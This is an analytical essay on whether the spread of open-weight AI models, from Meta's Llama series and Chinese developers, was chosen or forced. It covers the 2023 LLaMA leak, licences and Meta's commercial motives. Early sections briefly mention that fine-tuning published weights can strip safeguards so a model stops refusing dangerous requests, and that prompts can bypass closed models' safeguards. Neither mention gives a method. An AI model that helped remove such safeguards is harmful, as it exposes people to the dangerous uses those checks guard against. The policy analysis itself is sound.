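# Open-Weight AI Releases by Meta and Chinese Developers: Chosen or Forced?

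## Open weights, and what would make their spread a choice

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. Meta became the best-known publisher of such models with its Llama series, which began in 2023. Several Chinese developers followed, mainly Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Other leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish the weights of their best models.

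Capable AI models now circulate in copies that nobody can recall, and people disagree about why they spread. Some hold that AI capabilities spread whatever any one company decides, in which case a government that tries to limit access is mostly wasting its effort and should spend the money on defences. Others reply that these models spread because a few companies published them, and that those companies could stop. If so, a few companies in Menlo Park, Hangzhou and Beijing decide what the rest of the world can download.

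### What a downloader can do

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them by exposing the model to a very large number of examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that sends their requests to the model on servers the provider controls and returns its answers.

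NTIA, the telecommunications agency inside the US Department of Commerce, described in a 2024 report how people can alter a model once its weights are public. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it or merge it with other models. These changes usually take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, and then share the altered version.

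Downloaders can also run the model on their own hardware. A hospital or bank then does not have to send confidential records to an outside company, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model. API customers have more limited forms of some of these abilities. People do bypass closed models' safeguards with clever prompts, and some providers offer fine-tuning through the API, but the provider can monitor the traffic and close the account.

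Companies often call models of this kind open-source, which overstates what most of them release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says users must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. The developer must also supply the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights alone do not qualify. Slides on the definition by OSPO Alliance (2025) put Llama and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, among the systems that fall short, and give OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open-source AI. The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks even this definition is too loose, because it lets developers withhold some training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition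 of “Open Source AI”* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security, he called Llama and most models like it open source "in name only". A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, including commercial use, but a model released under one may still come without its training data or code.

The difference affects how a capability spreads. Someone who has the weights but not the training data and code can run and adapt the model but cannot repeat the training. They have to wait for somebody else to publish the next model.

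### Five routes

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first has it to others. The developer may publish the model's weights. Someone with authorised access may leak them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, or an outsider may break into the developer's systems and steal them. A capability can also spread without anyone copying the original weights. In distillation, a second developer collects an existing model's outputs, for which a customer's access may be enough, and trains its own model on them. In independent replication, a second developer reaches a similar capability through its own training.

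The first developer has full control only over publication. Better security makes a leak or theft less likely but doesn't rule it out. The developer can hinder distillation by limiting who may use its API and how heavily, but it loses some sales by doing so. It has almost no control over a rival's own training.

Distillation and replication do not by themselves make a capability public, however. A rival that trains an equivalent model has a second closed model, and the public can download it only if the rival publishes the weights, or if they are leaked or stolen and passed on. The exception is a capability so cheap to train that almost anyone can do it. People who argue that open release is inevitable tend to treat two predictions as one, that someone else will soon be able to build an equivalent model and that someone else will then release its weights.

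### The case that nobody can hold it back

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, including a ban on open-weight models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, since many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. Training a state-of-the-art model is expensive, but the expense is trivial for a state or a rich company, so enforcing nonproliferation would take unprecedented international coordination. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep increasing the number of actors who can build capable models.

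Restrictions on AI models become harder to enforce as the cost of training falls. Malicious actors ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical. Restrictions would have to grow steadily harsher to have the same effect. A society that relied on them would also be vulnerable if weights leaked or an adversary learned to train its own models.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but states could enforce them to a degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The essay argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck. It says adversaries can match the frontier within months, and restriction delays them by a few months at most before the capabilities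 "inevitably become widely available". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that AI lacks "excludable inputs", ingredients that a government could keep others from getting.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines strong technological determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism outright. They even cautiously recommend open model releases as a way to promote competition, which would make little sense if releases were inevitable. They do claim that no government could enforce a lasting ban without unacceptable consequences, but this is compatible with each release being a free decision by the company that makes it.

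Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the frontier and what the public can use is "at most a few months" because of open-weight models and widespread API access. Companies chose to offer both, so the short gap is weaker evidence than it seems that release makes no difference. The gap might be longer if companies offered neither.

The argument withstands this objection if it is applied to developers collectively. Suppose that *n* developers can each build a model of some given capability, and that each publishes it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 20 per cent, that chance is 36 per cent for two developers, about 67 per cent for five and about 89 per cent for ten. Each developer is free to withhold its model, but when there are ten, one firm's restraint changes the chance of publication very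 little. The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since developers watch one another and one government may be able to put pressure on several at once. Even so, the number of firms able to train a comparable model at the time probably matters more than any one firm's intentions.

### The case that restraint is ordinary

Before any of these releases, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that technology does not follow a fixed path. She was writing about the development of dangerous AI in general, so her argument applies only partly to publishing weights. She lists technologies with large economic value that societies have slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, such as nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep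 A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that "people make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces they face are weaker than commonly thought.

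Grace also complains that people tend to treat any finite quantity as either nothing or everything, so a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay at all. In a note, she cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom may be right, but his conjecture gives no dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much gloomier writer whom Grace also quotes, guessed that if the most safety-minded labs held back, Facebook's AI lab would reach the same catastrophic point perhaps a year later. Even a delay that short could be valuable, depending on what people did with it.

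Grace's cases are weaker support for restraint with weights than they might seem. Cloning a person or running a vaccine trial takes a laboratory and trained staff every time, but copying a file costs almost nothing. Her comparison fits much better before publication, when one company still holds the only copy, than afterward.

Nuclear weapons are also a mixed precedent. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, expected a wave of new nuclear states and formed a tacit partnership to limit it, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that uranium made it possible to limit the spread.

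### Technical forcing and other pressures

The disagreement is partly about what "forced" means. In the strict sense, a capability's spread is forced if the capability would have become freely downloadable at about the same time whatever the developer decided, and chosen if it spread because a developer published when it could have withheld.

Commercial pressure can make withholding weights less attractive, but companies can still choose to do it. A company may expect to lose users, customers or staff if it keeps its weights private while a rival gives comparable ones away. Governments can also push companies towards release or away from it, or leave them alone. In 2024 the US government considered restricting open weights, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of its report, advised against doing so. This advice was a political judgement, and it left the decision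 to the companies.

Belief in inevitability can add to the pressure. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher, 2025) argues that the conviction that AI will transform society creates a competitive push to move first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which most witnesses represented the technology industry. It finds that participants used their accounts of AI's past and future to make some forms of regulation look infeasible, or even anti-American. An executive who calls release unavoidable may be reporting a constraint or helping to create one, so a company's explanation is weaker evidence about its options than about its motives.

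### Four tests

Four questions help to tell chosen from forced diffusion in a particular case:

1. Did the firm have a workable alternative to publishing?
2. Did similarly placed firms choose otherwise?
3. Did the firm later change course?
4. How long is the counterfactual delay, that is, how much later would the capability have become freely downloadable without this release?

An alternative is workable if the firm could have taken it and stayed in the AI business, even at some disadvantage. Firms also have options between fully open and fully closed. NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer makes components available gradually and looks for problems at each stage, and structured access, under which vetted researchers might get the weights while the public does not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to release. A firm can also publish a smaller model and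 keep its flagship, the most capable model it offers, behind an API. Partial openness was already common in 2024, when NTIA observed that Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others had released weights, "though not always their most advanced models".

Comparing a company with other firms helps check what it claims about itself. If developers with similar money, chips, customers and home government kept their weights private and did well, the technology did not force publication. But true peers are hard to find, because developers differ in what they gain or lose by publishing. A developer with a large paying business gives up revenue, while a little-known challenger may gain attention it could not have bought. OpenAI's secrecy is therefore poor evidence of whether a young company in Hangzhou could keep its weights private and still do well.

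If a company later switches between open and closed releases, that is good evidence that it controlled its policy. It does not prove that the company could have switched earlier, because a firm may be able to close its models only after open ones have brought it customers.

The counterfactual delay is the hardest to establish. It is the time between the release and the date on which someone else would have made an equally capable model downloadable if the release had not happened. If the delay is close to zero, the spread was forced, whatever the firm intended. But nobody can observe the second date, because the release did happen.

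The open-closed lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers can observe this lag, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. NTIA recommended that the US government track it, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Benton Institute's summary of the agency's report.

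The lag between closed and open models does not measure how long one firm could delay open access by withholding its weights. Suppose that a closed model reaches some level in January, firm A publishes a match in July, and firm B publishes another in September. The lag is six months. A first estimate of the delay from A's withholding is two months, but this is probably too low, because B may have learned from A's weights and papers and would have needed longer without them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. If B built its model directly on A's weights, B could not have released that model without A's release.

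A firm's alternatives, its peers' choices and any changes of course help show whether it was free to decide. How long the public would otherwise have waited for an equally good model helps show whether the decision made any difference to them. A firm can be free to decide and still make little difference, for example if a rival would have released an equally good model a week later.

### A copy and a policy

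A company cannot take back weights it has published. It can remove them from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, but as NTIA points out, people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them by other means. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Nobody has a reliable count of the copies, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread and use of open models as difficult to establish. But the largest and most heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal take-down request has a better chance of working than it does against a file on a laptop.

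A release policy is easier to change, because it governs models that the company still holds. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Leach quotes, wrote that people have the most latitude when a technology is first introduced, and lose it as investment and habit set in. A company loses that latitude over a given set of weights on the day it publishes them, but it makes a new decision with each new model. Publishing Llama 2 did not oblige Meta to publish anything after it, even if users had come to expect more.

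NTIA concluded that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available. But it also noted that most research on dangerous capabilities uses models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

A company can write down its conditions for release in advance. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, allows Meta to release moderate-risk models with suitable mitigations, bars it from releasing high-risk ones, and requires it to stop development at critical risk. On paper, then, Meta treats release as a choice. But the framework is voluntary, and the report cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

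## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories could apply. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement, described the release as part of Meta's "commitment to open science". The licence ruled out commercial use. Anyone could download the code for running the model, but the code was of little use without the weights.

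LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta had trained fairly small models on a great deal of text so that they would be cheap to run. *LLaMA* reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. It also reported that this version could run on a single graphics processor, so anyone who obtained the files would not need a data centre to use it.

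### From application form to torrent

Someone got round the application process after about a week. On 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to a BitTorrent download of the weights. (Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March.) Somebody then opened a pull request, or proposed change, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, suggesting that the torrent link be added beside the application form to "save bandwidth".

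Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak had come from. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posted on GitHub as shawwn, found a script in the torrent with a working download link, which he took to be the leaker's personal link from Meta. If he was right, the leaker was an approved applicant or had an approved applicant's link.

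Presser published a script that used the link to fetch all four sizes, 219 gigabytes in total, in under two hours. Meta shut the link off a couple of hours later, but by then he had copied everything to another server. He argued that his opinion of the leak hardly mattered, because the torrent would stay available and determined hackers could get the model anyway. He was right about the torrent, but his script did make the model easier to get, because it was several times faster and people didn't have to use a torrent. He also thought that sharing such models wasn't dangerous yet but might become so within the next ten years.

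On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and the site complied. Two weeks later Meta asked GitHub to take down Presser's script. GitHub's copy of Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) records that GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, because Meta's agent had alleged that most of the copies infringed too. The takedowns removed convenient ways to download the model but could not stop the torrent.

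Meta publicly defended its approach in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, where a spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. The spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that Meta still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the balance had failed. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes him as saying that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who went looking for it.

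### Laptops, phones and a $600 chatbot

Within days people were running LLaMA on ordinary computers using llama.cpp, a program that relies on quantisation, or storing each weight less precisely to save memory. The smallest LLaMA needs about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reported on 13 March that people had the 4-bit version running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. It was "glacially" slow. A day later Willison added that an older Pixel phone was producing one token, or piece of a word, per second. He had not yet seen a robust comparison of the compressed model with the full one, so it was unclear how much compression reduced quality.

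The bigger versions needed better hardware, but not much of it. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, and another user ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Presser quotes a commenter who was renting an A100 for $1.50 an hour.

LLaMA was still awkward to use. It had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a user who wanted an answer had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally contain it. In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. They used 175 human-written examples of instructions and answers to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning on the generated examples took three hours on eight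 A100s, which would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

In a small blind comparison, the five student authors who had built Alpaca preferred its answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They used single requests, such as writing an email, and acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed especially prone to making things up, even compared with text-davinci-003.

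The $600 excludes nearly all the large costs, since Meta had already paid to train LLaMA and OpenAI had paid to train the model that wrote the examples. Alpaca shows that distillation can be very cheap for someone who already has good weights, but not that a university could have built a comparable model from scratch for $600.

Alpaca didn't need the leak either, because Stanford had authorised access to LLaMA. The team took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. But it published the data and the training method, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA could repeat the fine-tuning without paying for the examples. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, soon put a spin-off called Alpaca-LoRA on GitHub, and The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) noted that it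 could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi. Meta's licence still applied to all of this, but by then it did little to restrain people who were willing to ignore it.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and referred to Meta's "choice to distribute" the model. They wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, given how little protected it. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what safeguards Meta had used, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox, a restricted environment where researchers could run the model without taking a copy. They requested answers by 15 June.

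The letter was less hostile to open models than its critics suggested. The senators accepted that access to full models allows research that is harder to do on closed ones, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. They complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. This comparison was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a raw model that nobody had trained to refuse anything. One could also count that against Meta, since it distributed the model in that state.

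Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but told staff at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not appear to have published a formal reply. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was an implied threat meant to make companies reconsider open releases. The letter had no visible effect on Meta, which was reported the following week to be preparing a commercial version of LLaMA.

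### Could Meta have kept the weights?

Meta had workable alternatives. It could have run LLaMA on its own servers and given researchers access through an API, as the senators suggested. It could also have released only the smaller versions, or approved far fewer people for access. Each option would have made some research harder, particularly work that required modifying the model or examining its internals, but none would have threatened Meta's business, which did not depend on LLaMA.

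In March 2023, companies in a similar position to Meta were choosing to keep their newest models private. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public use theirs, if at all, through an app or an API. Google is the best comparison because it was also a very large advertising company with its own research laboratory, and it had not released its PaLM model. Some research collectives had published weights outright, as EleutherAI did with GPT-NeoX-20B, but openness was the purpose of those projects.

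The leak shows less about security than some people concluded. The headline of The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* called secure AI deployment more of a pipe dream, but the article explained that OpenAI could control how people used GPT-3 and ChatGPT because it gave them access only through an interface. Meta had sent complete copies of its model to outsiders and relied on a licence to stop them passing the files on.

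Restricting the files to approved recipients was likely to fail once there were enough of them, because a single leak is enough, however careful everybody else is. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with 10 recipients, 63 per cent with 100, and over 99 per cent with 500. Meta had not said how many people it approved. If the 4chan user had not posted the files, another recipient might well have done so a few weeks later.

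Something similar happened to Mistral in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's, as VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which might help a company trace a leak but did not prevent this one. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand a takedown there.

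Although Mensch called the leaked model old, early tests by users put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and some tests put it ahead of Mistral Medium, the company's flagship, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Willison's *Mixtral of experts* described Mistral Medium as closed and available through Mistral's API, so its users, unlike the early-access customer, had no weights to leak.

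So both leaks seem to have started with someone the developer had given a complete copy, or with that person's download link. They are good evidence that a developer cannot rely on a licence once it has given weights to outsiders, even a few. They are less useful for judging the risk to a flagship model that never leaves its developer's servers, because that risk comes from employees and thieves, including state-backed ones, and requires different defences.

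### How much sooner the public got it

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, thought LLaMA's release had made little difference to how fast language models spread. He told VentureBeat in June 2023 that the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had just released a better model, Falcon, with 40 billion parameters. If he was right about its quality, the public would have had a model at least as good as LLaMA by early June, about three months after the leak.

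The three-month estimate is rough. Manning was defending Meta's release, and he also said that LLaMA was better than anything the open-source collectives had put out, so the leak did give the public something new. A 40-billion-parameter model cannot replace a 7-billion-parameter one on a phone. The estimate also assumes that Falcon's developers gained nothing from LLaMA. Others did gain from Meta's work, and not only from the weights. In April 2023 the company Together began RedPajama, a project to rebuild LLaMA's training data from the description in a paper that Meta had deliberately published.

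On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, whose weights were available for most commercial uses. If Meta would have done this anyway, the leak gave the public a Meta model about four and a half months early. The leak's effect was much larger if it led Meta to release Llama 2 this way.

### Did the leak make Meta open?

Early in 2023, Meta required people to apply for LLaMA's weights and licensed them only for noncommercial use. The weights then leaked, developers built on them, and by July Meta was offering its next model to businesses. This sequence doesn't prove that the leak caused the change, but the leak could have influenced Meta in several ways. It showed how many people wanted such a model and how quickly they would improve it without pay. It also suggested that another application form would be pointless. And anyone at Meta who feared a scandal could see that the company had survived one.

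Documents from the time give this story only limited support. On 24 February, a week before the leak, Meta was already talking about open science and "further democratizing access", and it had shared earlier language models with researchers. Just after the leak, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Facebook was trying to use an "open access" niche to distinguish itself from its competitors. Anthropic is one of those competitors, but his remark shows that an outsider could see a commercial strategy in Meta's openness before the consequences of the leak were known.

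Meta's takedown requests suggest that in March it still wanted to decide who had the weights, which is harder to reconcile with the view that it welcomed the leak. They are not conclusive, because a company may also send such notices simply to protect its legal position. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported on 8 March that Meta said it would not discontinue its open research. This was a promise to continue its existing practice of giving weights to approved researchers.

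By June the plan had changed. VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report by The Information that the next version would be open to commercial use. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the model underlying it, would power AI agents for small businesses and creators on Meta's apps. Neither he nor the company gave the leak as a reason in any of these statements. It may still have been a factor, since a company has little incentive to say that a breach of its own licence led to its new strategy.

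The leak probably made it easier for Meta to drop the application form. It explains the commercial licence less well, because the leaked files gave nobody a legal right to build a business on them, and Meta could have continued to withhold that right. Meta could also have responded to the leak by offering its next model, which was still unpublished, only through an API, but it released the weights instead.

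## Meta's open releases, from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta's leaders argued for weeks in 2023 about whether to publish the weights of Llama 2. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, reconstructs the debate, partly from interviews with participants. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, the head of its research lab FAIR, wanted a wide release. They thought it would improve the model faster and at lower cost, which mattered because Meta seemed far behind its rivals.

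Other executives doubted that Meta could charge customers who had got used to a free model. They also worried about the legal consequences if someone used it for hacking. Two earlier releases had gone badly. In November 2022 Meta openly released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, which cited papers that did not exist. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. LeCun later said this reaction was why Meta made researchers apply for access to LLaMA. LLaMA then leaked and drew the senators' letter.

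Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, listened to all sides and then decided to release Llama 2. LeCun recalls him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released the model on 18 July 2023.

These recollections date from late 2024, when Llama looked like a success and its supporters had good reason to tell the story. But they include serious arguments against release, and nobody in Goldman's account claims that Meta had no alternative. In about eight months Meta had published one language model openly, restricted the next and then published its successor, so the technology probably did not determine all three decisions.

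Goldman's account also suggests that the leak influenced the decision more than Meta acknowledged at the time. LeCun says that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders and that people wrote to them asking for an open release. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), held eight days after Llama 2's release, Zuckerberg told investors that the adoption of the first model "really spurred us to go do Llama 2". He called the first model the "research version" and did not mention the leak, but many adopters had presumably used leaked copies.

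### The models and the licence

Meta released four main generations of open weights between July 2023 and April 2025, along with some smaller updates.

| Release | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 billion (Scout) and 400 billion (Maverick) |

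The models improved quickly. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the day Llama 3 came out, Zuckerberg said that the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. Goldman reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks.

That model also took far more computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta reported. The rule gives about 8.4 × 10^23 for the largest Llama 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Meta was giving away a model that had taken roughly 45 times as much computation as the one its executives had debated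 a year earlier. Few other companies could have paid for that training, and most of those that could were selling access to their own models.

Llama 4 switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token. Meta announced a much larger model, Behemoth, on the same day but did not publish its weights.

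Meta's licence allowed anyone to use Llama 2 commercially, except companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Those companies had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A company that passed that number later did not need one. Meta kept this rule through Llama 4. It also barred people from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, which ruled out distillation into a rival model, but it dropped this ban with Llama 3.1. Meta did not publish the training data.

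Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that the exception was for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which might resell Llama through their cloud services. He thought Meta should get a share of that revenue. He told Patel much the same, adding that Meta wasn't trying to stop those companies from using the model. Goldman describes the rule as mainly a way to deter Meta's big competitors. The wording fits her description at least as well as his, because the rule depends on a company's number of users, not its number of cloud customers. A social network of that size would need Meta's permission even to use Llama only in its own app.

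The money mattered little. By April 2024 Meta had deals with nearly all the major cloud companies, but Zuckerberg did not know how significant the income would be. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had already told analysts not to expect a separate line of revenue from Llama. Still, the rule shows that Meta could publish weights and keep some control over how the largest law-abiding companies used them.

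### Why free weights can pay an advertising company

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, people want more cars, so a carmaker gains even if it sells no petrol. A company can sometimes profit by making a complement of its own product cheap, especially if a powerful rival would otherwise supply the complement.

Meta mainly sells advertising. According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), its apps brought in $133.0 billion in 2023, of which $131.9 billion, about 99 per cent, came from ads. Language models help Meta build features that keep people in those apps or make the ads work better, such as an assistant or a tool that writes ad text.

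Zuckerberg's example was business messaging. It had done well in Thailand and Vietnam, where labour is cheaper, but in many countries few small businesses can afford to pay someone to answer customers' messages all day. If an AI agent could do this cheaply, many more businesses could use Meta's messaging services and would have a reason to buy ads that start a conversation with a customer.

Suppose an outside developer finds a way to run Llama with less computing power. Meta can use the method in its own data centres, where it runs the model for a very large number of people. It can then afford to add free AI features to more parts of its apps. If people spend more time in the apps, or message more businesses, Meta sells more advertising without having to charge anyone for the model. A competitor can download the same weights, but it doesn't get Instagram or its users.

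A company that earns its money from API fees could also benefit from outside improvements. But once it publishes its weights, any hosting company can sell the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. Competition between hosts then pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

Suppose two companies publish the weights of equally good models. Each spends $10 billion a year running models and saves 5 per cent of that, or $500 million, because outsiders improve its published weights. One sells advertising and loses no sales by publishing. The other makes a gross profit of $4 billion from API access and loses 30 per cent of it, or $1.2 billion. Publishing leaves the advertising company $500 million better off and the API company $700 million worse off.

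Zuckerberg was making this argument before Llama 2 was released. In April 2023, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he told investors that Meta didn't sell cloud computing and so had "different incentives" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. After the call, an analysis in Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, concluded that Meta saw an opportunity in open source but was not yet sure how to take advantage of it.

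Google's cloud business also makes it a less exact peer for Meta. Google, like Meta, makes its money mainly from advertising, but it also sells computing and access to AI models, and publishing its best models would have put some of that income at risk. Its decision to keep them closed doesn't show that Meta would have gained as much from doing the same.

### How good were the reasons?

Zuckerberg gave the fullest list of benefits on the call of 1 February 2024. He said outsiders would find flaws and make the models cheaper to run. If other companies built on Llama, Meta could add their innovations to its own products more easily. He also said openness would help Meta hire researchers, who liked to work on open systems.

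Zuckerberg told Patel that if Meta spent $100 billion or more on AI over time, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency would save it billions or tens of billions of dollars. One precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server and data-centre designs. Suppliers began to build to those designs in larger volumes, prices fell, and by his account Meta saved billions. Another precedent was the quantisation work that followed the first LLaMA.

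The server comparison is imperfect. Meta gains when other buyers drive down the price of servers because it buys servers itself, but it doesn't buy copies of Llama. Releasing Llama saves Meta money only if outsiders find improvements that its own engineers would have missed or found later, and those improvements also work at Meta's scale. Making a compressed model run on a laptop is useful, but it may not help much in a data centre. In the first-quarter 2024 call (Meta, 2024), Zuckerberg said he expected open-source contributions to improve the models further, but gave no estimate of how much.

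The evidence about hiring is better. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013 to run FAIR, LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would open-source the laboratory's work, and Zuckerberg told him not to worry. One recruit doesn't prove a general rule, but LeCun went on to shape the laboratory and press for the release of Llama 2. It is less clear that researchers like him needed Meta to publish its largest models, since papers, code and smaller models might have satisfied many of them.

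Zuckerberg felt most strongly about independence. In July 2024, he published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", alongside Llama 3.1. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he gave his experience of building on Apple's closed platform as a major reason for favouring open AI. He had told Patel that Apple sometimes refused to let Meta launch a feature, which bothered him more than the fees. He did not want a few AI companies to gain the same power over Meta.

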